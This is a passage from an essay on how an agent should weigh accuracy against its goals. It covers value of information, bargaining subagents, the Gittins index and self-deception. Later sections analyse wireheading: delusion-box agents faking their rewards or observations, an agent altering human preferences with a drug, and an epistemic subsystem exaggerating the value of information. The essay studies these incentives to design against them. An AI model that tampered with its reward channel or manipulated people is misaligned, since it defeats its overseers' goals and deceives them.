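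Strict priority is a bad way to settle this conflict, though. If accuracy came first, the robot would give up any number of deliveries for the slightest improvement in its map. If the goal came first, accuracy would only break ties, so the rule would be almost the same as comparing expected utilities.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a human's instruction to shut a machine down should outweigh the machine's task, however valuable the task is. Few people would give the accuracy of a map the same strict priority.

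### Bargains and vetoes

If the parts are subagents, they could negotiate. In John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, the parties choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement.

Suppose the agent has two tasks. The first is worth 10 units of utility, and during it the agent can gain up to two bits of information by giving up 5 units for each. The second is worth 4 units, and the agent can gain up to two equally useful bits by giving up 2 units for each. If the epistemic and goal-directed subsystems fail to agree, neither gets anything.

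If the parts bargain over each task separately, they buy one bit in each, because buying no bits or two bits would make the product zero. The agent ends up with 5 + 2 = 7 units and two bits. It could have had 10 units by buying both bits during the second task, so bargaining case by case wasted 3 units, just as the inconsistent trades did. If the parts bargain once over both tasks, they choose 10 units and two bits, because 10 × 2 = 20 is the largest product available.

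So a single bargain over everything can avoid waste, and in effect it chooses λ. But the result depends on what each part would get without an agreement, which may have nothing to do with how useful the information is.

In *Why Subagents?*, the researcher John Wentworth considers committees whose members can each veto any change. He imagines an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom. No single utility function over toppings describes this, but a committee does, with one member who likes pepperoni and another who likes mushrooms. Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any preferences that aren't circular, and that nobody can exploit it. He gives financial markets as an example, since traders reject deals that make them worse off and the market as a whole has no utility function.

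If each subsystem could veto any deal, the agent would often get stuck. The goal-directed subsystem would veto giving up 2 units for one bit of information, and the epistemic subsystem would veto giving up one bit for 5 units. Accepting both deals would have left the agent with the same amount of information and 3 more units, so neither subsystem would have had a reason to veto them as a package.

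In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth withdrew his claim for a similar reason. In his new example, John and David must both agree to any change of pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

They would do better to sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only effect is to replace some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. Wentworth concluded that members of a committee have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the committee acts like a single utility maximizer.

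The argument has gaps, and *Why Not Subagents?* lists several of them. The members still have to agree on a contract. They must look ahead when they sign it, even though they consider only the next pizza when they trade. They may also disagree about which offers are likely to come, and then there might be no probabilities that suit both.

### Does avoiding waste require complete preferences?

Wentworth's committee keeps what it has whenever its members disagree. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers a more flexible agent in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). This agent violates completeness, the condition that an agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.

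Indifference ends when either option improves slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it gains a dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent could have a similar gap between a better map and a faster delivery.

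The usual argument for completeness is that gaps in an agent's preferences can lead it into a loss. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley replies that nothing in its preferences forces it to make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. He argues that if the agent knows which offers are coming and can reason backwards from them, the rule protects it without ever making it act against its preferences.

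The rule also works for the agent that can buy one bit for 5 units and then another for 2. Suppose it has no settled rate and buys the first bit. It must then buy the second too, because otherwise it would have one bit for 5 units when it could have waited and got one for 2. It ends up with two bits for 7 units. If it turns down the first offer, it is free to accept or refuse the second. It wastes nothing in either case, and it never has to decide in advance what a bit is worth.

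Thornley concluded more broadly that none of the "coherence theorems" cited by Yudkowsky and others proves their claim that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility or else waste something it wants. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve waste. The complete class theorem connects unwasteful policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

A critic responded with a short theorem. If an agent puts a price on every swap between possible worlds, and nobody can take its money through a series of swaps that ends where it began, then its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but said that it rules out only circular preferences. It also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every swap. The critic agreed that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition, but thought the definition was odd, because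 people who summarize a theorem in English rarely list all its assumptions. By the end they mostly disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and sets out to prove that it is false in general.

Wentworth had complained some years earlier, in a review of Yudkowsky's essay, that most critics knew only von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. He considered others more important, including the complete class theorem, but that theorem doesn't answer Thornley because it also assumes completeness. Another reviewer argued that, without further assumptions, any behaviour can count as maximizing some utility function. Wentworth replied that this is true only if the agent's resources are defined trivially. The exchange-rate argument avoids this problem because it specifies the two resources that the agent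 could waste.

Thornley is right that an agent can avoid waste without having complete preferences. But his objection is weaker when accuracy is only a means. The robot can choose the plan that leads to 9 deliveries over the one that leads to 8 without weighing knowledge against deliveries. Incomplete preferences are a bigger problem for an agent like the astronomer, who may have no settled view of how much telescope time the age of a star is worth.

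*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that designers whose machines learn by maximizing a single numerical reward have to exclude goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. People with such goals can easily look irrational. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently the next time. An observer might then see her give up 5 for one bit, but refuse to give up 2 for another, and conclude that she had made a mistake.

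### Dents in the set and differences in belief

The weighted sum also depends on convexity. Suppose an agent has only three policies, which give utility and accuracy of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), and it can't toss a coin to choose between them. The middle policy is unwasteful, but no value of λ selects it, because it beats the first only if λ is at least 1.5 and the third only if λ is at most about 0.67.

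Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can miss unwasteful policies when an agent isn't allowed to randomize. They favour a different formula, Tchebycheff scalarization, which calculates how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on each measure and minimizes the largest weighted shortfall. In the example, the best possible result is 10 on each measure. With equal weights, the three policies' largest shortfalls are 10, 6 and 10, so this formula selects the middle policy.

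An agent that can toss a coin avoids this problem. Using a fair coin to choose between the two extreme policies gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both measures. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes more generally that weighted sums are enough once an agent can mix its policies. In any case, a dent in the set is a problem only for the weighted sum. An agent that wants accuracy as a means can compare the expected utilities of its three policies directly, whatever shape they make on a graph.

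A less obvious assumption is that both parts use the same probabilities. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing it.

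No fixed weighting of their utilities produces this policy. Once the robot sees the cake, the colour doesn't affect how much either of them would enjoy it, so a robot with equal weights always cuts the cake in half. Critch and Russell prove that the weights should instead shift over time towards whoever predicted the robot's observations better. This problem doesn't arise in an agent whose planner takes all its probabilities from the epistemic part, but it could if each part were a subagent with its own world model.

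### One module or consistent behaviour?

The argument doesn't require an agent to merge its two subsystems, or even to represent the value of accuracy as a number. Robert might find it offensive to put a price on a life and instead adjust his spending until he couldn't find a way to save anyone else, but his choices would still be consistent with some price.

Separate parts can behave consistently if they use the same exchange rate. In the example with two tasks, an engineer could tell both parts to treat a bit as worth 3 units. They would then take both of the bits that require giving up 2 units and neither of the bits that require giving up 5, which gives the agent 10 units and two bits without any negotiation. A single module could still waste value if its choices depended on how the options were worded.

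A shared measure of value depends on honest reports from the epistemic part, because the planner can't determine by itself whether two bits of information are equally useful. If the engineer rewards the epistemic part for every bit it acquires, that part can gain by exaggerating how useful the next one will be.

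## When is information worth its price?

An agent that compares expected values has to work out what each piece of information is worth. The usual measure is the value of information, which is the gain in expected utility from choosing after learning it instead of before. The agent should get the information if this gain is greater than the expected utility it gives up to get it.

The umbrella example shows how to calculate what information is worth. With a 0.3 chance of rain, taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 7.7 and leaving it at home had 7.0. Suppose the walker can first consult a forecast that is always right. If it predicts rain, she will take the umbrella and get 7. Otherwise she will leave it and get 10. Her expected utility rises to 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.1, so the forecast is worth 1.4 units to her. A forecast that is right 80% of the time would raise her expected utility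 to 8.4, so it would be worth 0.7.

Some forecasts are worth nothing to her. She should leave the umbrella behind only if the chance of rain is below about 0.22. A forecast that could only move her estimate to 0.25 or 0.5 would make her beliefs more accurate on average, but she would take the umbrella either way.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never has a negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. Let e stand for a possible result of looking, P(e) for its probability, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has learned e. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for all the possible results, so the best it can expect is

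max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, and expects

Σ P(e) × [max over a of EU(a | e)]

If the agent acted now, it would choose some act a\*. After any result, a\* is still available, so the best act is at least as good as a\*. Each term in the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term for a\*, and the total is at least as large as the total for a\*. Looking is strictly better if there is some chance that the result will make another act better than a\*.

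In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy. If a government gives each American state the tax regime that maximizes that state's income, national income will be at least as high as under any single nationwide regime.

Others had found the result before Good. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s but never published it. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) draws attention to a neglected forerunner that Hosiasson published in 1931.

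The theorem is about averages, so true information can still lead to a worse choice. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so he would stay in. If he learns that it isn't raining, the average rises to 10 and he goes out. If it turns out to be windy, he gets 6, when without the information he would have stayed in and got 8. But before he learns whether it is raining, he can expect ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8, or about 9.3, which is more than the 8 he would get without finding out.

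The proof relies on several conditions:

- Looking costs nothing, including time and lost opportunities.
- The agent can ignore what it learns and keep to its original choice.
- Looking doesn't change the relevant facts or what the available acts would achieve.
- The agent will learn which one of a set of propositions is true, where exactly one of them must be.
- The agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the act with the highest expected utility.
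- It has a single probability for each state of the world, and that probability doesn't depend on which act it chooses.

The first condition is easy to relax, because the agent can subtract what it loses by looking from what it gains. Pettigrew also shows that the agent doesn't need to know in advance which decision it will face, as long as it accounts for anything the decision itself reveals. A robot can therefore put a value on mapping a building before it knows where its next delivery will be.

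### Testing a new drug

In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment*, David Manheim wrote that his medical AI should weigh the risks of trying an uncertain treatment against the benefits, but he gave no figures.

Suppose the standard treatment cures 50% of patients. A new one cures either 70%, with probability 0.4, or 30%, with probability 0.6. On average it cures 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%, so the standard treatment is better for any single patient. Now suppose a trial on 20 patients would establish which cure rate the new treatment has.

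- Price: 20 patients each lose 4 percentage points, which is 0.8 expected cures.
- Benefit: later patients get the new drug if it is the good one and the standard treatment if it isn't. Their average cure rate is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58%, a gain of 0.08 cures per patient.

The trial is worth running if more than 10 patients follow. This assumes that the trial settles the matter, but the assumption makes little difference. In practice, the doctors would switch to the new drug if it cured at least 11 of the 20 patients, and they would choose correctly about 95% of the time if the drug was good and 98% of the time if it was bad. That lowers the gain per later patient to about 0.074, and the trial is still worth running if at least 11 patients follow.

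A part of the AI that cared only about accuracy would keep testing past that point. Suppose that the new drug cures 6 of the 20 patients. The chance that it is the good drug falls to about 1 in 1,300, and it would take at least nine more cures in a row to change the choice. Pettigrew describes a version of Good's theorem for accuracy, which the philosopher Graham Oddie proved in 1997. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, evidence that might change an agent's beliefs improves their expected accuracy. Here, testing one more patient would lower the expected Brier penalty for the belief that the drug is the good one by less than a millionth, and would reduce the expected number of cures by about 0.2.

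Pettigrew concludes that an agent can stop having practical reasons to inquire while still having epistemic ones. Unless the agent is certain of the answer, it will always expect some further evidence to make its beliefs more accurate, although that evidence may be unavailable or require too many resources to gather.

Manheim's self-driving car had an uncertain estimate of how deadly a collision with a pedestrian would be. A better estimate has no value in ordinary driving, because the car should avoid pedestrians regardless. It could matter in an emergency, if the only alternative to hitting a pedestrian was to swerve into a wall and hurt a passenger. Even then, finding out by experiment would injure or kill someone, and the car's designers could get the same information from crash records.

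### Exploring over many choices

The trial separated learning from treatment, but a doctor can also learn from each patient before choosing for the next. A planner that handles this optimally has to consider how each result would change its beliefs. If n patients remain and its present belief is b, the most cures it can expect is

Vₙ(b) = max over a of [r(b, a) + E Vₙ₋₁(b′)]

Here r(b, a) is the chance that treatment a will cure the next patient, b′ is what the planner will believe after seeing the result, and E is an average over the possible results.

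With only two patients left, the doctor should give both the standard treatment, which gives an expected 1.00 cures. Starting with the new drug gives 0.98, even if the doctor goes back to the standard treatment after a failure. With three patients, the standard treatment gives 1.50 and starting with the new drug gives about 1.51. The first patient's chance of a cure is 4 percentage points lower, but the result can improve two later choices. The new drug becomes worth trying with far fewer patients for this doctor than for the one who committed to a trial of 20, because she can stop using it after the first failure.

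The formula rewards learning only through its second term, since a better-informed doctor will make better choices later. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* makes the same point about partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts in stages without seeing the full state of its world. One of its test cases is a small maze with two possible goals, where the agent starts halfway between them and a sign in the opposite direction shows which is real. The right goal is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth −10, so guessing is worth −4.5 on average. The agent walks away from both goals, reads the sign and comes back.

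Exploring doesn't always conflict with pursuing the goal. In another of the essay's test cases, the agent has to check three corners of a grid to find the one that contains the reward, so the most informative moves are also the ones that could win it the reward.

Exact planning quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible histories grows with every treatment and every patient, and considering them takes time and computation. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found an exact shortcut for one class of problems. In these problems, the agent picks one option at a time, only the option it picks changes, each later reward counts for a fixed fraction β of the one before, and results from one option give no information about the others. Gittins showed that the agent can calculate a separate number for each option, now called its Gittins index, and always pick the option with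 the highest index.

The index is the best average return that an option can offer to someone who is free to stop at any time:

G = max over stopping rules of (expected discounted rewards ÷ expected discounted number of tries)

The standard treatment's index is 0.5, its known cure rate. Suppose that each patient counts for 0.9 as much as the one before. The new drug's index is then about 0.58, obtained by stopping as soon as failures outnumber cures. The doctor should therefore try the new drug first, although its average cure rate is only 0.46. If the first patient isn't cured, the new drug's index drops to just under 0.50, and she should go back to the standard treatment for good.

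This optimal policy often fails to find the truth. If the new drug cures 70% of patients, there is still a 3 in 7 chance that failures will at some point outnumber cures and she will abandon it. An epistemic subsystem designed only for accuracy would favor more testing, but the goal-directed one would not, because the burden of further testing falls on patients who count for more than those who would benefit.

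Suppose a doctor gives later patients more weight, so that each counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. The new drug's index after a first failure is then about 0.55, so she should try it again. A cure would only bring her back to her original estimate of 46%, so no single result could justify the next test, but a longer series could. Pettigrew compares inquiries like this to a course of dental treatment, which can be worth starting even if some of the steps make things worse.

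### Curiosity bonuses

Many machine learning systems can't plan over their own future beliefs in this way. Their designers may instead add a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for visiting unfamiliar situations or for observations that the system predicted badly. The bonus encourages the system to explore when rewards are rare. (Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, builds a similar term into its objective.)

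A bonus for prediction error has a well-known flaw, the "noisy TV" problem. If a robot exploring a building finds a television showing random static, it can never predict the next picture, so it keeps receiving the bonus for as long as it watches. Similarly, a robot that predicts tosses of a fair coin has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25 on every toss, even when it knows the coin is fair. The bonus doesn't distinguish ignorance that observation can reduce from randomness that it can't.

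Designers can avoid this by rewarding the expected improvement in the system's beliefs instead of its errors. Tossing a coin known to be fair then earns nothing, because another toss wouldn't change what the robot believes. But this bonus still treats all knowledge alike. Pettigrew mentions counting the blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn, which might greatly improve someone's accuracy about something that hardly matters. In 1966, the operations researcher Ronald Howard made a related objection to Claude Shannon's measure of information, which doesn't distinguish between equally random processes even when their economic consequences are very different. He proposed measuring information by what a decision-maker would pay a clairvoyant to resolve the uncertainty.

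Pettigrew's solution is to give important propositions more weight when measuring accuracy. If the agent wants accuracy only as a means, the designer has to choose those weights by estimating which facts the agent will use, which is what the bonus was meant to avoid. Like the weight λ, a bonus is most defensible as a rough substitute for future benefits that the planner can't account for.

### When looking changes the situation

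Good's theorem fails when gathering information changes what the agent can achieve. Skyrms takes an example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott needs it and asks whether it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it earlier to make sure. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a reader who could find out who the villain is in a crime novel before deciding whether to read it. If she found out, she would prefer to read a biography, but she would have enjoyed the novel more if she hadn't looked.

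Other people's reactions can also make information harmful. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing this in 1971. Suppose two farmers know that one of their fields will flood but not which. The dry field will yield 100 tonnes and the flooded one nothing, and each farmer values a harvest at the square root of its size. If they agree to share, each gets 50 tonnes, worth about 7.1. If a free public forecast names the field before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse to share. Each farmer then has an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 5 on average. A farmer who could read the forecast in secret would expect about 8.5, because the other farmer would still agree to share and he could sign only if his own field was going to flood.

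An agent may also distrust its future self. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain, which will make him conclude the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Another of his characters, the compulsive loser, updates his beliefs correctly and then picks the worst option. Both may do better to choose before the evidence arrives. Likewise, a planner that expects the epistemic subsystem to misread a test, or to exaggerate the result, has a good reason to turn down the test even if it is free.

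### Evidence that is false or hard to identify

In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das argues that free evidence can harm even an agent that updates in the standard way and always maximizes expected utility. His first example is someone about to look at a wall. She is 99% sure it is red, but there is a 1% chance that it is white under a red light, which would make it look red. Suppose that her evidence after looking will be that the wall is red, even if it is white. She will then be certain that it is red in either case.

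Now she has to choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red and a sure payment of 0.995. The bet is currently worth 0.99 to her, so she should take the payment. After looking, she would value the bet at 1 and choose it. She knows this in advance, so she expects to lose 0.005 by looking first.

False evidence can, unsurprisingly, do harm, so Das gives a second case in which all the evidence is true. An agent is 0.99 confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. She gives a probability of 0.005 each to two other possibilities, which she knows can't both hold: the wall is white under a red light, or it is ordinary wood smeared with sandalwood perfume. If the wall is only lit to look red, her evidence will be just that it is sandalwood. That rules out the perfume, so her confidence that the wall is both red and sandalwood rises to about 0.995. If the sandalwood is fake, her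 evidence will be just that the wall is red, and her confidence rises by the same amount. If both are genuine, it rises to 1. Suppose she can choose between a sure payment of 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is both red and sandalwood. She now prefers the payment, but whatever evidence she gets, she would then turn it down for the bet.

Ahmed and Salow give an example in which the loss is certain. A clock has no markings, and its single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A quick look shows the direction only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so an even number now seems more likely than an odd one. The reverse happens whenever the hand is at an even number. If a bet on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and the prize is a dollar, the viewer will always buy the losing bet after looking.

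Das's first case depends on evidence that can be false. In the sandalwood and clock cases, the evidence is true but the agent can't tell exactly what it is. If the clock's viewer knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53. Pettigrew discusses a rule by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, by which an agent updates on the fact that it received certain evidence instead of on the evidence itself. Under this rule, free evidence never lowers expected utility, even if it may be false. In the first wall case, the woman would get the same evidence whether the wall was red or white, so her confidence would stay at 0.99 and she would still take the sure payment.

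The rule helps only an agent that can follow it. A robot with a reliable log of its camera's output could update on what the log contains, so Das's first case shouldn't be a problem for it. Someone glancing at a blurry clock may have no such record to check. Ahmed and Salow suggest a principle that covers both agents. An agent should make its action depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. Looking is usually a way to do this, but a computer that placed the right bet for the viewer would also work, even if she never found out where the hand was pointing.

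The clock also shows that practical and epistemic value can conflict. Pettigrew considers a version with 12 positions that all seem equally likely. Looking makes the viewer's beliefs more accurate on average, but guarantees a loss if she is going to bet on whether the position is odd or even. If she values accuracy for its own sake, she needs an exchange rate between accuracy and utility. For example, if she values an improvement of 0.1 in her Brier score as much as 0.2 units of utility, she would add twice her expected gain in accuracy to her expected practical gain, so λ is 2 in the weighted sum U + λA.

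### Agents that rationally refuse free information

Some people avoid free information because they don't maximize expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Pettigrew discusses the economist Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer bets with known odds, so they would choose a bet on red over one on black, but a bet on "black or yellow" over one on "red or yellow".

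Suppose they could learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing. If it isn't, both choices are between red and black, so their preference then must conflict with one of their earlier ones. They would therefore pay to avoid the information. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents that judge each option by its lowest expected value across a range of probabilities. Free information can harm these agents in a single decision if they have to act on it, but not if they can commit to ignoring it.

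In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to also take a second box that visibly contains $1,000. Under evidential decision theory, the value of an act is the payoff the agent should expect on learning that it has chosen that act. By this measure, if the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the closed box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000.

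Skyrms supposes that the agent may look inside the closed box first, and that the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. Once an evidential theorist has seen the contents, she will take both boxes, since that is worth $1,000 more either way. Looking is therefore a sign that the closed box is probably empty, so she should turn down the offer even though looking is free.

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about, so a causal theorist has no objection to looking in the closed box. But Schwarz describes a case where she too would do better without the evidence. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take without any evidence, and has put a dollar in that one. Someone else offers the agent a note that is 90% likely to name the right box. She is certain to get the dollar if she doesn't read the note, but if she reads it, she will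 follow it and can expect only 90 cents. Good's proof assumes that choosing without evidence is worth only as much as the act with the highest expected value. Here each box has an expected value of 50 cents, but choosing without evidence is worth a dollar because the psychologist has put the money in the box she would choose.

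## Would a unified agent ever deceive itself?

An agent with a single utility function may still have a motive for false belief, even if sharing one aim ends the conflict between its epistemic and goal-directed subsystems. The motive depends on what the utility function measures. An agent that wants a particular observation may do best by faking it. An agent that wants something in the outside world has no reason to fake its observations, but it may still gain from a false belief that has useful side effects.

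### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagined a "delusion box" that every observation from the environment passes through before it reaches the agent. The box runs a program that at first passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it to show, for example, a clean room whatever the camera sees.

Ring and Orseau considered four variants of AIXI, each with one world model and one utility function, and therefore no rival subsystems. They assumed that the agents had explored enough to be confident that the delusion box existed, and argued for what each would do, giving formal proofs only where they could.

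The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 every time. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), because even in a world without a box the reward can't exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

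p > 1 / (2 − r)

The threshold is about 0.67 if honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. *Delusion Box*, a wiki entry on the idea, notes that Yudkowsky earlier made a similar argument about AIXI and its reward channel.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that the goal has been met, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose honest work takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three. Faking is then 128 times as valuable if the box exists, so the agent will try it even if it thinks the box has only a 1 in 100 chance of existing.

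The prediction-seeking agent gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It makes fewer mistakes learning that there is a box than learning how the complicated world behind it works. Once it is confident about the box, it can program the box to output an endless row of zeros and predict every one of them.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out possible environments. The box can't help it for long, because the agent wrote the program and so learns nothing about the world from the output. Ring and Orseau argued that this agent alone would avoid constant use of the box, and concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. However, its utility function gives it no reason to clean a room or deliver a parcel. It also prefers observations it can't predict, so the noisy television that traps a curious robot could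 trap this agent too.

Agents can use a delusion box without believing anything false. The reward-seeking agent replaces only the reward and still receives accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves by replacing their observations, but they do so because they correctly understand what the box does.

Accurate beliefs remain useful to agents that can be harmed. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive unaltered, since it can collect full reward for as long as its code stays unchanged. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it needs information about threats but real observations bring prediction errors.

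### Judging a plan by the present goal

All three agents that use the box are unified, so merging the two subsystems is not enough to prevent wireheading. The AI researcher Daniel Dewey proposed a different remedy in 2011, the observation-utility agent. It judges each plan with the world model and the utility function that it has now:

EV(plan) = Σ P_now(s | plan) × U_now(s)

A unified agent uses its present utility function to evaluate possible futures, including what happens in them to its own sensors and memory. What the agent will believe in a given future doesn't matter unless that function gives weight to it.

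When the cleaning robot's planner counted the rooms believed clean, hanging photographs in front of the cameras could score higher than cleaning. An observation-utility robot whose goal is clean rooms gives cleaning a 6, because it would clean six rooms, and gives the photographs a 0, because they would clean none. The robot can predict that the photographs would fool it, but neither this nor greater skill at forgery raises their score.

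Dewey's formal version applies the utility function to the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent judged observations alone, so it scored a real clean room and a faked one equally. A utility function that also depends on actions can give a low score to any history in which the agent reprogrammed the box.

Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that a reward-seeking agent works against one safeguard after another, while an observation-utility agent doesn't have this problem. This design makes even their sealed reward box safer. If the agent uses the box to score the predicted results of each plan before acting, a plan to tamper with the box gets a low score.

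The design relies on an accurate world model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts this but points out that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Specifying the utility function is a harder problem. If the designers' definition of a clean room includes a photograph of one, the robot will hang photographs without deceiving itself. Dewey suggested that the agent could learn its utility function over time, starting from a range of possibilities set by people. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a related design that treats rewards as evidence about what the utility function is. They still had to restrict the agent's actions to remove the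 incentive to wirehead.

An agent that learns from people could also manipulate them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that has correctly learned to satisfy human preferences might hand it out, because the altered preferences would be easier to satisfy. The agent would have tampered with people's preferences while all its own beliefs remained accurate.

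### False beliefs with useful effects

An observation-utility agent rejects the photographs because believing a room is clean doesn't clean it. But some false beliefs do bring about things an agent wants, and in those cases the same calculation can lead it to deceive itself.

Suppose that a patient will get pain relief worth 4 units if she believes that a sugar pill contains a painkiller. The false belief has a cost. If someone offers her a real painkiller that would be worth 10 units to her, she will turn it down because she thinks she has already had one. Let p be the chance of such an offer. Before taking the pill, she can work out that being fooled is worth

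4 − 10p

She should arrange to be fooled if p is below 0.4. Her present beliefs are accurate and her utility function refers to real pain, so she passes Dewey's test and still chooses a false belief. (She would need help, perhaps from a nurse who swaps the pills and a way to forget having asked for it.)

Confidence can work the same way. A tennis player who overrates her serve may hit it more freely, and this may win her more points than she loses by attempting risky shots.

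In a third kind of case, other people react to what the agent believes. Suppose a woman is selling a used car that she thinks has a 50% chance of lasting another year. Buyers can tell how confident she really is, and will pay $1,000 times the probability she believes. If she can talk herself into 90%, she will get $900 instead of $500. Lying wouldn't work, because the buyers would notice. The harm from her false belief depends on what other decisions she bases on it, such as whether to lend the car to her brother for a long drive before she sells it.

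The forum essay *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs* collects situations in which accurate beliefs do harm, several of them from Bostrom. Learning that a close friend has died can make someone dangerously depressed. Under Stalin, it was dangerous to know that the official account of his wife's death, which blamed appendicitis, was false. Learning the ending of a film can spoil it. Most of these are reasons to remain ignorant, which is a weaker conclusion than that an agent should deceive itself. For example, a filmgoer can avoid spoilers without believing anything false about the ending.

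### Does useful self-deception require a defect?

A common reply is that accurate beliefs do harm only if something is wrong with the agent. On this view, if a true belief predictably leads to a bad choice, the fault is in how the agent makes choices, and the agent should repair that fault instead of adopting a false belief to compensate for it.

This reply works well for some of the cases. A commenter on *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs* had been using recorded predictions to track his goals. After his first son was born, he began to fall short of them, and his forecasts showed that several important projects would probably fail. His motivation collapsed, and he took months to recover. The forecasts may have been accurate, but a low chance of success isn't always a reason to stop. A project worth 100 units with a 10% chance of success has an expected value of 10, so a planner that compared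 this with the 5 units of effort required would have kept working.

Depression can involve a similar mistake. Someone may learn something painful but true and falsely conclude that nothing will ever be worth doing again. The false conclusion causes the harm. Likewise, an athlete doesn't have to think she will win to concentrate on the next shot. If false confidence helps only because it stops her from worrying, she would do better to learn to stop worrying without it.

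But the reply fails when a belief has effects that don't pass through the agent's choices. The patient with the sugar pill makes no mistake in reasoning about her pain. Her body responds to her expectations, just as it might respond to a change in temperature. The car seller also chooses well given her beliefs. She would get less for the car if her estimate of its value were honest, because buyers can tell what her estimate is. In the secret police case, the defect is in the government.

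A physical agent stores its beliefs in a brain or a memory chip, where other people may be able to inspect them and where they can affect the rest of its body. Someone could call all of these cases defects too, because a perfect agent's beliefs would affect the world only through its choices. But then every physical agent would have defects, and the reply would be true by definition.

The reply does show that a false belief is usually a second-best solution. The car seller would do better to keep an accurate estimate in a sealed envelope, adopt the optimistic one for the sale, and open the envelope before lending the car to anyone. Some separation between her two estimates would thus help her even though she has only one goal, unless the buyers could read the envelope too.

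Even when self-deception would help, an agent that updates its beliefs correctly can't just decide to believe something. As long as the seller remembers why she adopted the 90% estimate, she has good reason to go back to 50%. The plan works only if she hides or destroys some of her evidence. She isn't yet deceived when she decides to do this, so the person she deceives is her later self, who may have to make choices that nobody foresaw.

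### One false belief for many true ones

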